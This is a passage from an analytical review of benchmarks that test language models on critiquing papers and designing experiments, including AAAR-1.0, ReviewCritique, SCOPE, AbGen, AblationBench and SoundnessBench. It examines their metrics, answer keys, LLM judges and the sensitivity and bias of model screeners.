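| Human reviews | | | | 7.69 |

The best and worst models differ by fewer than 7 points of F1, and OLMo-7B scores higher than Llama 3.1-70B, which is ten times its size. Precision is nearly the same for all the models. The closed models lead because their recall is higher, which Lou and colleagues attribute to their longer lists of weaknesses. Adding a comment can never lower recall, and it gives the model another chance of a close match. *Beyond Rating* (2026), which compares AI reviews with human ones on a different dataset, reports a similar bias. Models appeared to summarise papers better than people did because richer text gets a higher similarity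 score. Precision again varied little between models.

As with ExperimentDesign, there is no human F1 to compare with the models' scores. Lou and colleagues could have produced one without new data by holding out one reviewer per paper and scoring that reviewer's list against the other reviewers' lists. They could also have estimated a bad list's score by comparing each model's comments with the reviews of a different paper.

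*DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the metric. It separates human criticisms from ReviewCritique into 1,374 that experts had accepted and 364 that experts had rejected. GPT-4o's comments had an F1 of 46.24% against the accepted criticisms and 41.11% against the rejected ones. This 5-point gap may overstate how well the metric distinguishes the two groups, because the shorter list of rejected criticisms offers fewer chances of a match. A model seems to get most of its score for raising the points reviewers usually raise, whether or not the paper has those faults.

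The metric also undervalues real faults that reviewers missed. Zou and colleagues had three senior PhD students judge 50 comments that matched the reviews poorly, taken from five systems. The students accepted 71.4% of GPT-4o's comments and 88.9% of those from DIAGPaper, a system in which some AI agents propose weaknesses and another defends the paper. About ten comments per system is too few to rank the systems, but most of the comments were apparently valid. DIAGPaper also scored an F1 of 51.89% on the AAAR-1.0 data, against 47.43% for GPT-4o in the same tests. Given the metric's flaws, the students' verdicts are better evidence than the F1 scores that DIAGPaper is an improvement.

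### Reading a paper in pieces

The papers average 9,811 words, so Lou and colleagues split each one into pieces of 3,000 words for closed models and 2,000 for open ones. The model listed the weaknesses of each piece, and the team combined the lists. Even for models that can take in a whole paper, this worked better than giving them the paper all at once, though the team had expected it to be unnecessary.

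| What GPT-4o read | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole paper in pieces of 3,000 words | 47.73% | 42.09% | 55.48% |
| Up to 20,000 words at once | 45.47% | 42.97% | 48.51% |
| The first 3,000 words only | 45.74% | 43.45% | 48.54% |

After reading some of the output, Lou and colleagues concluded that models skip important sections when given the whole paper, and that splitting it into pieces forces them to consider each part. That may well be true of the models of 2024, but a model that answers four times also produces more comments. A longer list alone would produce the pattern in the table, where recall rises by 7 points and precision falls slightly. A fairer comparison would have asked for the same number of weaknesses from the model given the whole paper. A model reading in pieces may also complain that an experiment is missing when it is in the next piece, and similarity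 scores won't reveal that error.

The oddest result is in the last row, where GPT-4o did as well after reading only the opening of a paper as after reading all of it, although many serious faults show up only in the experiments. Either it got nothing from the later sections, or the metric didn't count what it found there.

Giving GPT-4o all the figures and tables as images did not help either. Its F1 fell to 46.58%, even though reviewers made about one criticism per paper that concerned a figure or table. The reviewing component of AI Scientist, an agent meant to automate whole research projects, runs GPT-4o several times and has it criticise its own drafts. This more elaborate prompting produced an even lower F1 of 45.05% and reduced ITF-IDF from 5.95 to 2.23.

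### ITF-IDF: specific and varied comments

Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, introduced ITF-IDF a few months before AAAR-1.0 adopted it. They adapted it from TF-IDF, a standard measure in search engines that gives a word more weight if it is rare elsewhere. Take a comment in a review with *m* comments, in a collection that covers *w* papers. Let *O* be the sum of the comment's similarities to all the comments in its own review, itself included, so that *O* is roughly how many times the review makes the same point. Let *R* be the sum, over all the papers, of its similarity to the closest comment on each, which is roughly how many papers receive the same criticism. The comment's score is

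log(*m* / *O*) × log(*w* / *R*),

and ITF-IDF averages this over the comments on each paper and then over the papers.

Suppose ten papers receive four comments each, and any two comments are either identical (similarity 1) or unrelated (0). A comment that appears only once across all the papers scores log 4 × log 10, or about 3.2 with natural logarithms. If five of the ten papers receive the same comment, the score falls to log 4 × log 2, or about 1.0. If all ten receive it, the second factor is log 1 and the score is zero. A specific criticism that is repeated in all four comments on one paper also scores zero, because the first factor is log 1.

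A list with only one comment also always scores zero, however good the comment is. Longer lists can score higher, since eight unique comments in the example would get 4.8 each instead of 3.2. This may have helped model-written lists that were joined from several pieces.

ITF-IDF separates the models far better than F1 does. The open models score between about 1 and 2.6, most of the closed ones just under 6, and human reviews 7.69. These scores fit Lou and colleagues' description of most of the models' comments as vague and showing little knowledge of recent work. But ITF-IDF doesn't measure whether a comment is true. Zou and colleagues give the example of a false criticism generated by Mistral-7B, that a paper on the language model COCO-LM contributes nothing significant in method or theory. The criticism would still look specific because it names COCO-LM and two of its test sets.

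Du and colleagues counted similarities below 0.5 as zero, which matters for reproducing the scores. Lou and colleagues probably used a cut-off too, although their printed formula doesn't include one. Du and colleagues' score for human reviews was 6.04 with the cut-off and only 1.22 without it, so Lou and colleagues' 7.69 would be hard to reach without one.

### Forty experts check 380 reviews

ReviewCritique was originally a separate dataset by Du and colleagues, some of whom also worked on AAAR-1.0. It covers 100 papers on language processing, half of them accepted, from ICLR and NeurIPS between 2020 and 2023. The team split the papers' 380 reviews into 11,376 one-sentence segments. They recruited 40 annotators who had each published several first-author papers at leading venues, and 15 of them had served as area chairs.

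An annotator read the original submission, all the reviews, the authors' reply and the area chair's summary, then marked each sentence as deficient or not and explained every deficient mark. Each annotator handled one paper a week, and the work took six months. A sentence counts as deficient if it

- contains a factual error or misreads the paper;
- lacks constructive feedback;
- expresses an overly subjective, emotional or offensive judgement;
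- alleges a fault without evidence, as in "This work misses some related work."

Using the authors' replies as the answer key would have taken less work, but Du and colleagues rejected this because authors exaggerate, give in to unfair demands to please reviewers, and leave many bad comments unanswered.

The annotators sorted the deficient sentences into 23 types. Three types account for 61% of the faults in human reviews: misunderstanding the paper (22.9%), overlooking something the paper plainly states (19.6%), and lacking the expertise to make the point (18.2%). Vague criticism is next, at 9.3%.

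Du and colleagues also had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus write 60 reviews of 20 of the papers. A separate group of annotators, who had not been told that models wrote these reviews, marked 14.0% of the sentences as deficient, compared with 6.3% for human reviews. The most common fault, at 30.5%, was asking for work outside the paper's scope. The models also gave accepted and rejected papers nearly the same average score out of ten (7.43 and 7.47), whereas human reviewers gave 6.41 and 4.81. A model that reviews this way could still score quite well on PaperWeakness, because most reviewers' lists include something similar to a request for more experiments.

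### Agreement between annotators

Two annotators independently marked each paper's reviews, and a senior expert with experience as an area chair settled their disagreements. Du and colleagues do not report how often the two annotators agreed, so readers have no measure of how reliable the labels are. This is a serious omission because several of the criteria are matters of opinion.

*Defend* (Khatri and Patwardhan, 2026) later divided the reviews of four of the papers into 185 longer segments and labelled them again. One researcher labelled the segments and another checked the labels. Before discussion, they agreed on 86% of the deficiency labels and 74% of the error types. Chance alone could produce similar agreement on deficiency. If two people each marked a random 6.3% of sentences as deficient, the share in the full dataset, they would agree on 88%. The share of deficient segments was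 probably higher in the new version, which would make 86% harder to reach by chance. But the checker also saw the first researcher's labels, which may have raised agreement.

Duan and Li (2026), in *TADDLE*, reduced the 23 types to six and applied them to reviews written by models. Two experts labelled 90 reviews, and their agreement on whether a review was deficient was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is only indirect evidence about judging sentences, because the experts judged whole reviews, but it suggests substantial agreement with plenty of room for dispute.

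### The yardstick for 21.99%

With "deficient" as the positive answer, 713 of the 11,376 sentences are positive, or 6.27%. A program that flags every sentence has a precision of 6.27% and a recall of 100%, so

F1 = 2 × 0.0627 × 1 / (0.0627 + 1) ≈ 11.8%.

Du and colleagues calculated F1 for each paper and then averaged, which would probably make the program's score slightly lower.

ReviewCritique tested each model with two prompts, one asking for a verdict on every sentence of a review and the other asking only for a list of the deficient sentences. It also combined the answers in two ways, counting a sentence as flagged if both prompts flagged it or if either did. Claude 3 Opus had the best F1, 21.99%, when either prompt was enough, with a precision of 16.94% and a recall of 42.12%. GPT-4 reached an F1 of 20.66% and Gemini 1.5 reached 20.34%. The best F1 for Llama 3-8B was 14.88%, not far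 above the score for flagging every sentence, though it was given shortened papers.

The best model scored nearly twice the yardstick, which shows some ability but not enough to be useful. The average paper has about 114 review sentences, of which 7 are deficient. At Claude's precision and recall, an area chair would get about 18 flagged sentences per paper, of which 3 would be deficient and 15 would be false alarms. Checking the flags would take a lot of work, and the area chair would still have to read the other sentences to find the 4 deficient ones that Claude missed.

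### Wrong criticism and undeserved praise

The models were much better at finding some faults than others. Claude found 100 of the 140 sentences in which a reviewer had overlooked something in the paper, and 111 of the 163 misunderstandings. It found only 2 of 20 faults in the "writing" category, 3 of 13 in "experiment" and 2 of 41 inaccurate summaries. Across all types, the counts give a recall of 61%, well above the 42% in the main results. Averaging by paper might explain some of the difference, but the counts are a more reliable guide to which faults are hard to find than to how many Claude found.

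Du and colleagues connect the hard types to the models' own failings as reviewers, such as their habit of praising the writing of every paper. The definitions suggest a simpler explanation for two of them, "writing" and "experiment". In both, the deficient sentence is a compliment, because the reviewer praised writing that the annotator thought unclear or experiments that the annotator wanted more of. The prompts listed the four criteria above, none of which clearly covers undeserved praise. They also included the authors' replies, which would help a model find misunderstandings, since authors protest about those, but authors rarely protest about compliments.

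### Explaining the faults

When a model correctly flagged a sentence, Du and colleagues compared its explanation with the expert's. They used ROUGE and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings. With the prompt that asked only for deficient sentences, Claude scored highest, with 20.18 on the single-word form of ROUGE and 57.28 on BERTScore. Llama 3-8B had the lowest BERTScore, 55.23.

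Du and colleagues conclude that models can identify some deficient sentences but struggle to explain what is wrong with them. The evidence that they struggle with explanations is weak. All six models score within about 2 points of each other on BERTScore, and there is no score for a second expert explaining the same fault. ROUGE was also misleading for the explanations in ExperimentDesign. The study did not include a human check of whether each explanation was right, which would have settled the question.

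### Newer results on the same reviews

All these scores are for models from the first half of 2024. The 2025 version of AAAR-1.0 reprinted them, although Lou and colleagues ran newer models such as o3-mini on the other three tasks. Later researchers have mostly studied different questions instead of testing new models on the original one.

In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) argued that the criteria of Du and colleagues were too vague and that a label on a single sentence can't capture the reasoning behind a criticism. They looked only for criticisms that rest on a false premise and questions that the paper already answers. Fifteen graduate students checked reviews of 40 ICLR papers and found that 15.2% of weaknesses and 26.4% of questions were faulty in this sense. Eight leading models of 2025 detected these faults with an F1 of between 40% and 50%. This is about twice the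 earlier 21.99%, but a high F1 is easier to reach here because faults are more common. Flagging everything would score about 26% on the weaknesses and 42% on the questions.

The same adjustment matters for Duan and Li's results. Of their 90 test reviews, 28 were deficient, so flagging every review as deficient would score 47%. Four general-purpose models scored between 47% and 59%, and a system trained for the task scored 82%. However, many of the reviews were written by models told to commit a particular fault, so the trained system may have learned to recognise the effects of those instructions.

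*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) is the most recent test on the original reviews. It keeps only the factual errors from ReviewCritique, which make up 4.8% of the comments once the reviews written by models are included. Scores are given as AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen faulty comment as less likely to be correct than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 50. GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, scored 63.2 when it judged one comment at a time with the whole paper in front of it, and 49.3 with its reasoning switched off. The paper's own system, which splits a comment into separate claims before checking them, scored 64.1 at best.

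These are poor scores for a model two years newer than Claude 3 Opus, on what should be the most objective part of the task. The answer key is probably part of the reason, since Song and colleagues note that existing expert annotations label factual errors inconsistently. The format is probably another, because a single sentence taken out of a review often doesn't contain enough of the reviewer's argument for anyone to check it. The median ReviewCritique comment is 17 words long, and GPT-5.5 saw it without the rest of the review or the authors' reply. On two other sets of reviews, with median comments of 48 and 70 words, the model scored 66.9 and 67.8, and even without reasoning it scored 66.5 and 63.7.

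## Writing a complete experiment plan: SCOPE and the ablation benchmarks

To test its filter for repeated pages, the hypothetical team needs more than a list of experiments. It also has to choose the training data, the arithmetic tests, the older filters to compare against and the measure of success. AAAR-1.0 only checked whether a model's list of experiments matched the paper's, so these choices counted for little in its scores. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SCOPE, a benchmark that scores the choices separately.

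### Three hundred popular papers

Liu and colleagues collected more than 5,200 papers from ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS and ranked them by the popularity of their code on GitHub, the site where most AI researchers publish it. Visitors can "star" a project to bookmark it or "fork" it to make their own copy. For a paper with *S* stars and *F* forks, the ranking score is

½ × [*z*(ln(1 + *S*)) + *z*(ln(1 + *F*))],

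where *z* subtracts the average over all the papers and divides by the standard deviation, which gives stars and forks equal weight. The top 300 papers cover 19 areas, from robotics to learning theory. Popular code suggests that a method works for other people, but not necessarily that its experiments were well designed. Contamination is also more likely, because models have probably seen more text about these papers than about obscure ones.

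A model receives a paper's research questions, claimed contributions and related work, a description of each module of the method, and any constraints, such as limited computing hardware. It has to propose the experiments, datasets, baselines and metrics (the measures of performance) without seeing the paper's own. Under the prompt's rules, the model may not look up the paper or use any dataset or baseline that first appeared in 2025 or later.

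In practice, some of the answers leak into the input, because it includes a summary of the paper's findings, which is hard to write without naming the tests. The published input for SE-Agent, a system that improves coding agents by revising and combining their earlier attempts, names the test set, both metrics and both baselines. On that task, GPT-5.2 scored 4 out of 5 for baselines and 5 for metrics. A leak doesn't guarantee a good score, though. The input for Animate-X, which animates cartoon characters, names three test sets, but DeepSeek-V3.2 left one out of its plan and scored 1 for datasets.

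The ban on anything from 2025 causes the opposite problem. SongBloom compares its model, which generates songs from lyrics, with eight other systems. Several of these, including Suno v4.5 and ACE-Step, came out in 2025, so a model that obeyed the prompt could not have named them.

Language models did nearly all the work of turning papers into SCOPE's tasks. One model extracted the method and experiments into a fixed format and checked the result against the paper. Another scored the extraction out of 50, and any that scored below 35 went back for revision. Liu and colleagues describe a human check of how plans were graded, but none of the extraction. Researchers wrote the keys for AAAR-1.0 and for *AbGen*, a benchmark of ablation studies (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025). When a second expert checked AbGen's 1,500 examples, 273 (18%) contained errors and needed revision. Models may make more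 or fewer mistakes than that, but without a similar check nobody knows how many remain in SCOPE's key.

### Six scores and a rule for fatal flaws

Three of the six scores are for planning the main experiments, the ablation studies, and further analysis, such as how sensitive the method is to its settings. The other three are for resources, which are the datasets, baselines and metrics. An LLM judge, GPT-5.2, compares each part with the original and gives it 0 to 5 points. To avoid penalising the same mistake twice, the judge ignores the names of datasets and baselines when it scores the planning.

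A part automatically scores zero if it names a dataset or baseline that doesn't exist, uses a metric that makes no sense for the task, or breaks a stated constraint. Without search, this happened in 1% of GPT-5.2's plans and 13% of Kimi-K2's. The other five parts keep their points, so a plan built on an invented dataset could in principle still score 25 out of 30.

A part scores 4 if it matches the original and 5 if it improves on it. An exact copy of the published plan would therefore score about 24, so totals are better compared with 24 than with the maximum of 30.

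### Good plans, unmatched resources

Liu and colleagues tested seven models, all from the second half of 2025. The last column of the table is for OptED, their own staged workflow, which they tried on six of the models.

| Model | Planning (of 15) | Resources (of 15) | Total (of 30) | Total with web search | Total with OptED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.80 | 6.82 | 18.62 | 18.38 | 19.68 |
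| GPT-5.2 | 11.43 | 6.78 | 18.22 | 16.77 | 20.47 |
| Kimi-K2 | 9.93 | 5.69 | 15.62 | 15.60 | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.21 | 5.71 | 13.92 | 13.76 | 17.98 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.80 | 5.25 | 13.05 | 12.88 | 14.86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.18 | 5.48 | 12.65 | 12.66 | 14.42 |
| Grok-4 | 7.30 | 5.25 | 12.55 | 13.12 | 16.79 |

Claude's plans averaged 18.62 in total, the best result without OptED. Planning contributed 11.80 of this, with 3.19 for main experiments, 3.99 for ablation studies and 4.62 for analysis. Resources contributed the other 6.82, with 2.01 for datasets, 2.27 for baselines and 2.54 for metrics. Liu and colleagues give an overall mean of 14.81, which seems to include the runs with search. The seven totals without search average 14.95.

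Every model scored higher for planning than for resources, by an average of 2.78 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the choice of datasets, baselines and metrics is the main bottleneck. But some of the gap must come from the scoring, because the judge accepts equivalent alternatives in the planning parts, while scores for the resource parts depend heavily on naming what the paper used. A dataset counts as "key" if the paper used it in the main experiment and at least two others. A plan that misses every key dataset can score at most 1 for datasets, however suitable its alternatives are.

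Plans can apparently also lose points for sound additions. SE-Agent's paper tested only on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 proposed that test set and two other versions of it, and scored 3 out of 5 for datasets. Liu and colleagues call the additions well motivated and attribute the lost points to differences from the paper's reporting conventions. SCOPE has no expert baseline, so it is unclear how many points a human team would lose in the same way.

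Other low scores reflect real faults in the plans. Qwen3-Max scored 9 out of 30 on SongBloom, largely because its plan's main experiment tested the song generator as a finished product. The paper's claims were about a new way of building and training such a generator, but the plan included retraining only in an ablation study.

Claude's 4.62 for analysis, by contrast, is suspiciously high. The maximum is 5, so at least 62% of its plans must have scored 5, which means the judge preferred them to the published analysis. Papers may skimp on analysis, but a model can also propose any number of extra analyses without having to run them, and the rubric doesn't penalize the resources they would require beyond the stated constraints.

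### Search and the staged workflow

Web search made no statistically significant difference to the total scores of five of the seven models. It lowered GPT-5.2's total by 1.45 points: its three resource scores rose by 0.14 to 0.21 points each, but its three planning scores fell by 0.48 to 0.82 each. The share of DeepSeek-V3.2's plans with a fatal flaw rose from 7.67% to 14% with search. Liu and colleagues suggest that unfiltered search results interfere with a model's reasoning about the plan.

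OptED separates the two activities. The model first uses search to choose datasets and baselines, and records a reason for each choice. It then designs the experiments in a fresh context, and finally assembles the report. In the first two stages, it makes one change or search at a time and reads the result before the next. It is also given written norms, such as changing only one variable in each ablation.

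All six models scored higher than they had with plain search, by 2.8 points on average. For GPT-5.2, separating the stages raised the total from 16.77 to 18.51, about what it had scored without search, which fits the idea that search was interfering. Working in small steps raised it to 20.31, and the norms added only 0.16. The norms resemble the rubric, so it is reassuring that they added so little. But the first two stages allow up to 70 and 50 steps, and Liu and colleagues did not give the plain prompts a comparable amount of computation, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

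### AbGen: ablation studies graded by experts

AbGen covers only one part of a plan, but experts graded the answers. Its examples come from 807 language processing papers published in 2024. A model reads a paper's background, method and main results, then designs an ablation study of a named component in up to 300 words.

Experts scored each design from 1 to 5 on importance, faithfulness to the paper's set-up, and soundness, which includes being clear enough to reproduce. They graded each design before seeing the paper's own ablation study, and could then adjust their scores if they had overlooked something. This order gives a sound alternative to that study a much fairer chance than SCOPE does. The experts agreed well on the 40 designs that four of them graded separately, with Cohen's kappa between 0.71 and 0.78.

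One failed design concerned a classifier that detects political bias in news articles. Its training labels came from a published chart that places news outlets on the left or right. A small DeepSeek model was asked for an ablation study of this outside source and proposed training the classifier without any labels. The expert objected that this would redefine the task instead of testing a part of the method.

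Human feedback seemed to fix many such failures. Zhao and colleagues took 20 poor designs from GPT-4o, had experts comment in at most 50 words, and asked the model to try again. The average soundness score rose from 2.0 to 4.6. But because they had picked the worst designs, a second attempt without feedback would probably have scored higher too.

### Can a model grade a plan?

Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini grade the designs on the same three criteria, giving it the original ablation study for reference. The table shows the average across the criteria. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

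| Who designed the study | Experts' grade | LLM judge's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.80 | 4.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 4.11 | 4.68 |
| o4-mini | 4.00 | 4.65 |
| GPT-4o | 3.82 | 4.57 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3.28 | 4.39 |

The two columns are based on different samples, and the human designs cover only 20 examples. Still, experts rated the human designs 0.69 points higher than the best model's, while the judge's scores showed no difference. A developer relying on this judge in 2025 would have concluded that models already designed ablation studies as well as researchers did.

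Zhao and colleagues then tested 14 models as judges on 1,800 graded designs, which were 18 models' answers to the same 100 examples. For each example, they calculated the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' scores across the 18 answers, then averaged the results. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 0.31 for overall quality, which means its scores account for less than a tenth of the variation in the experts' scores. GPT-4.1-mini reached 0.19.

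The same judges did much better at ranking whole models. Zhao and colleagues averaged each model's scores over the 100 examples, then compared the judges' rankings with the experts' using Kendall's correlation, which depends on how many pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings. The best judge, QwQ-32B, reached 0.88, which without ties would mean the same order for about 94% of pairs. Averaging over 100 examples shrinks independent errors to a tenth of their size, so a judge that is poor on any one design can still rank models well. But averaging doesn't remove an error that the judge makes every time, such as failing to detect what makes the human designs better.

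SCOPE's judge looks far more reliable than AbGen's judges. One expert graded 60 plans with the same rubric, and Liu and colleagues compared the scores using a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. The kappa was between 0.73 and 0.80 for the six parts. GPT-5.2 is a stronger judge than those in AbGen, and the rubric describes what each score requires. The test was also easier, because AbGen's judges had to tell apart 18 answers to one question, whereas the SCOPE sample had 60 different tasks and the judge could gain agreement just by noticing which tasks had gone badly. Liu and colleagues also revised the rubric and prompt until the judge agreed with the expert, apparently on the same 60 plans. Scores of 5 were rare in that sample, so it is weak evidence of whether experts would agree with the high scores the judge gave Claude's analyses.

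Specific questions seem to be easier for a judge than overall grades. *Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) turned each of 200 ICML papers into yes-or-no questions that any reasonable plan should satisfy, such as whether the plan defines a certain kind of metric. Two people gave the same answer to 88.4% of the questions on 30 plans. GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.94 as a judge against the human answers, and all five judges tested were more likely to pass a bad item than to fail a good one. The remaining difficulty is writing fair questions. A model derived these from the published papers, and one asks whether the plan cites a particular paper "or similar work".

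More recent judges come closer to experts on single plans, partly because the experts in these studies agree less. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests how agents plan experiments to decide between hypotheses, the correlation between experts and an LLM judge on individual attempts was 0.59 and 0.72 in two comparisons, against 0.65 between experts. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 research proposals and their scores had a correlation of 0.56. The three best LLM judges reached 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average, and the paper calls this comparable. It is slightly worse than it looks, because an average of two people is less noisy than one person. If *r* is the correlation between any two experts, a third expert's correlation with the average of the other two would be

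*r* / √((1 + *r*) / 2) = 0.56 / √0.78 ≈ 0.63.

The judges therefore fell a little short of another expert, though with 50 proposals the difference could be chance.

GPT-5.2's double role in SCOPE remains a problem. *IdeaScientist* found that one judge, Qwen3.6-27B, had a negligible bias towards its own model family and that Claude 4.8 had a larger one, so this bias has to be measured for each judge. Without search, Claude narrowly beat GPT-5.2 in SCOPE, which rules out an overwhelming bias. With OptED, GPT-5.2 led by 0.79 points, which a modest bias could explain. The safer reading is that both models were clearly ahead of the other five, but their order is uncertain.

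### AblationBench: finding the missing ablation

*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) matches a model's answers to a reference list instead of grading them, much as AAAR-1.0 does. In the first of two tasks, the model reads a paper up to the end of its method section and proposes up to five ablation studies. The reference list contains 230 ablations that people extracted from 83 papers. In the second task, the model reads a complete ICLR submission and names two missing ablations. The reference list for this task contains the ablations that reviewers of 350 submissions asked for.

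A proposal matches if it changes the same component in a compatible way. Three models vote on each match, and each model gets the items in a different order. The panel had an F1 of 0.79 and a kappa of 0.62 against human labels.

A revised version of the benchmark includes models from 2026. The best, GPT-5.4, had a precision of 35%, a recall of 52% and an F1 of 39% on the first task, and an F1 of 31% on the second. Models were better at proposing to remove a component than at proposing a sensible replacement, and they often suggested adjusting a numerical setting instead. Letting GPT-5.4 work as an agent made almost no difference. Huang and colleagues likewise found that an agent with a literature search did no better than a single prompt.

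AblationBench does have an expert baseline. Ten PhD students, who were told to spend at least an hour on an unfamiliar paper, reached an F1 of 66% on the first task, against 43% for the model on the same papers. The students' lead is probably real but somewhat inflated. Abramovich and Chechik excluded five other students who had misunderstood the task or left parts of the form blank. The students could also propose fewer than five ablations, while models tended to propose all five. The median paper has three ablation studies, so five separate proposals for such a paper can have a precision of at most 60%.

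The benchmark also provides some evidence on whether the published plan is a fair answer key. Abramovich and Chechik examined 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals for papers outside the test set and found that 58 matched the paper, while only 7 of the other 47 were valuable alternatives. In AAAR-1.0, by contrast, experts judged many of the unmatched experiments necessary. An ablation study must test a component described in the method section, which leaves less room for good ideas that the researchers didn't use. There is much more room in a whole experiment plan, so SCOPE's comparison with a single published plan is harder to defend.

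## Deciding whether a proposal is sound before it is run: SoundnessBench

A laboratory that lets AI agents propose experiments needs a way to reject bad plans before they use up computing time. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this screening. A model reads a hypothesis and the experiments planned to test it, without any results, and classifies the proposal as high or low soundness. A proposal is sound if its experiments can properly test the hypothesis, even if the idea is unoriginal or turns out to be wrong.

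### From 35,209 submissions to 1,099 proposals

SoundnessBench draws on 35,209 submissions to ICLR from 2022 to 2026 and their 137,940 reviews. It uses the reviewers' separate soundness scores, on a scale up to 4, rather than their overall ratings, which also reward novelty. It includes only papers whose reviewers were fairly confident (at least 3 out of 5 on average) and gave similar soundness scores (a standard deviation below 0.15 after rescaling). It labels papers with a mean soundness score of 3 or more "high" and those with a mean of 2 or less "low", and excludes the rest.

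This left 641 sound proposals, with a mean score of 3.22, and 458 weak ones, with a mean of 1.77. According to Ho and colleagues' project page, these proposals received 4,391 reviews, or about four each. The agreement filter removes much of the noise that the NeurIPS experiments found in reviewers' opinions. It also removes the borderline proposals, which a real screener would have to judge and would probably get wrong more often.

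Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each paper into a proposal, keeping close to the original wording but leaving out results and any hint of whether the hypothesis held up. To check the proposals, GPT-5.4 split each one into individual claims, a search program found the three passages in the paper most relevant to each claim, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decided whether those passages supported it. A proposal passed if at least 70% of its claims were supported, and about two thirds did. This check catches invented details but not omissions, so if Gemini 2.5 Pro left out a control experiment that the paper described, a sound plan would look weaker than it was.

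Some of the weak proposals are very weak. Reviewers gave a soundness score of 1.0 to a proposal to replace a standard component of neural networks with the absolute-value function, |*x*|, and test it only on MNIST, an old and easy set of handwritten digits.

### A second key from twelve researchers

The reviewers had read complete papers, so their scores are only proxy labels for the soundness of a proposal. A reviewer may have given a low score because the results didn't support the claims, or because the team carried out a good plan badly. Neither fault is visible in the proposal, so it would be unfair to penalize a model for missing it.

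In a small early audit, two annotators found the reviewers' label defensible in 84.6% of their checks. But they already knew the label and could consult the paper, which makes agreement easier. For a later version of the benchmark, Ho and colleagues had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the label or the paper, as the models do.

| | Experts: sound | Experts: weak |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: sound | 69 | 50 |
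| Reviewers: weak | 17 | 191 |

The two keys agree on 260 proposals (80%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53. The experts confirmed 92% of the reviewers' "weak" labels but only 58% of the "sound" ones. A model's false-positive rate is the share of weak proposals that it judges sound, so it depends only on the weak labels, which are the more reliable ones.

Only one expert judged each proposal, so we can't tell how often two experts would have agreed. In *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026), three experts rated the soundness of 226 individual criticisms of papers, and the average correlation between pairs of experts was 0.64. Judging a whole proposal is probably no easier, so some of the 67 disagreements in the table likely come from the experts' mistakes.

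### Two prompts, opposite mistakes

Ho and colleagues tested 12 models, from GPT-4o (2024) to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both early 2026). In the standard prompt, they described a high-soundness proposal as having a clear hypothesis, controlled experiments, and suitable baselines and metrics, and asked the model to justify its verdict step by step before giving it. In the strict prompt, they told the model to answer "low" unless the evidence of rigour was clear and compelling. The table uses the reviewers' labels.

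| Model | Weak passed, standard | Sound passed, standard | Weak passed, strict | Sound passed, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 98.9% | 12.9% | 25.0% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 86.2% | 84.6% | 49.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.2% | 98.4% | 26.6% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.3% | 98.1% | 23.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.4% | 92.5% | 16.2% | 32.4% |
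| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 96.1% | 10.9% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 73.4% | 90.6% | 4.4% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 5.6% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 49.3% | 76.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under the standard prompt, the models passed an average of 74.0% of the weak proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones. Ho and colleagues call this tendency to pass weak proposals an optimism bias. Under the strict prompt, the models passed only 19.9% of the weak proposals, but they also passed only 36.1% of the sound ones.

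GPT-5.4 was the least lenient model under the standard prompt and rejected every proposal under the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly three quarters of the weak proposals under the standard prompt but was fairly balanced under the strict one. Two developers who each tried a different prompt could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which model to use.

### Moving a threshold and telling good from bad

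Suppose a model in effect gives each proposal a score and passes every proposal above some threshold. Raising the threshold makes the model reject more weak proposals but also more sound ones. The model can reject more weak proposals without rejecting more sound ones only if its scores separate the two groups better.

Psychologists have long separated these two properties of a judge. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes sensitivity as the ability to distinguish signal from noise, and the criterion as the tendency to prefer one answer. Let *H* be the share of sound proposals that a model passes and *FA* the share of weak ones. With *z* as the inverse of the normal distribution function, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

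*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*),

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)].

Here *d*′ is the sensitivity, which is zero for a model that passes sound and weak proposals at the same rate. The criterion *c* is negative for a lenient judge and positive for a strict one. The formulas assume that the scores of sound and weak proposals follow normal distributions with equal variance, which is an approximation.

| Judge | Sensitivity *d*′ | Criterion *c* |
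|---|---|---|
| Average rates, standard prompt | 0.75 | −1.02 |
| Average rates, strict prompt | 0.49 | +0.60 |
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 1.04 | −0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard prompt | 1.33 | −1.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 1.01 | +0.08 |

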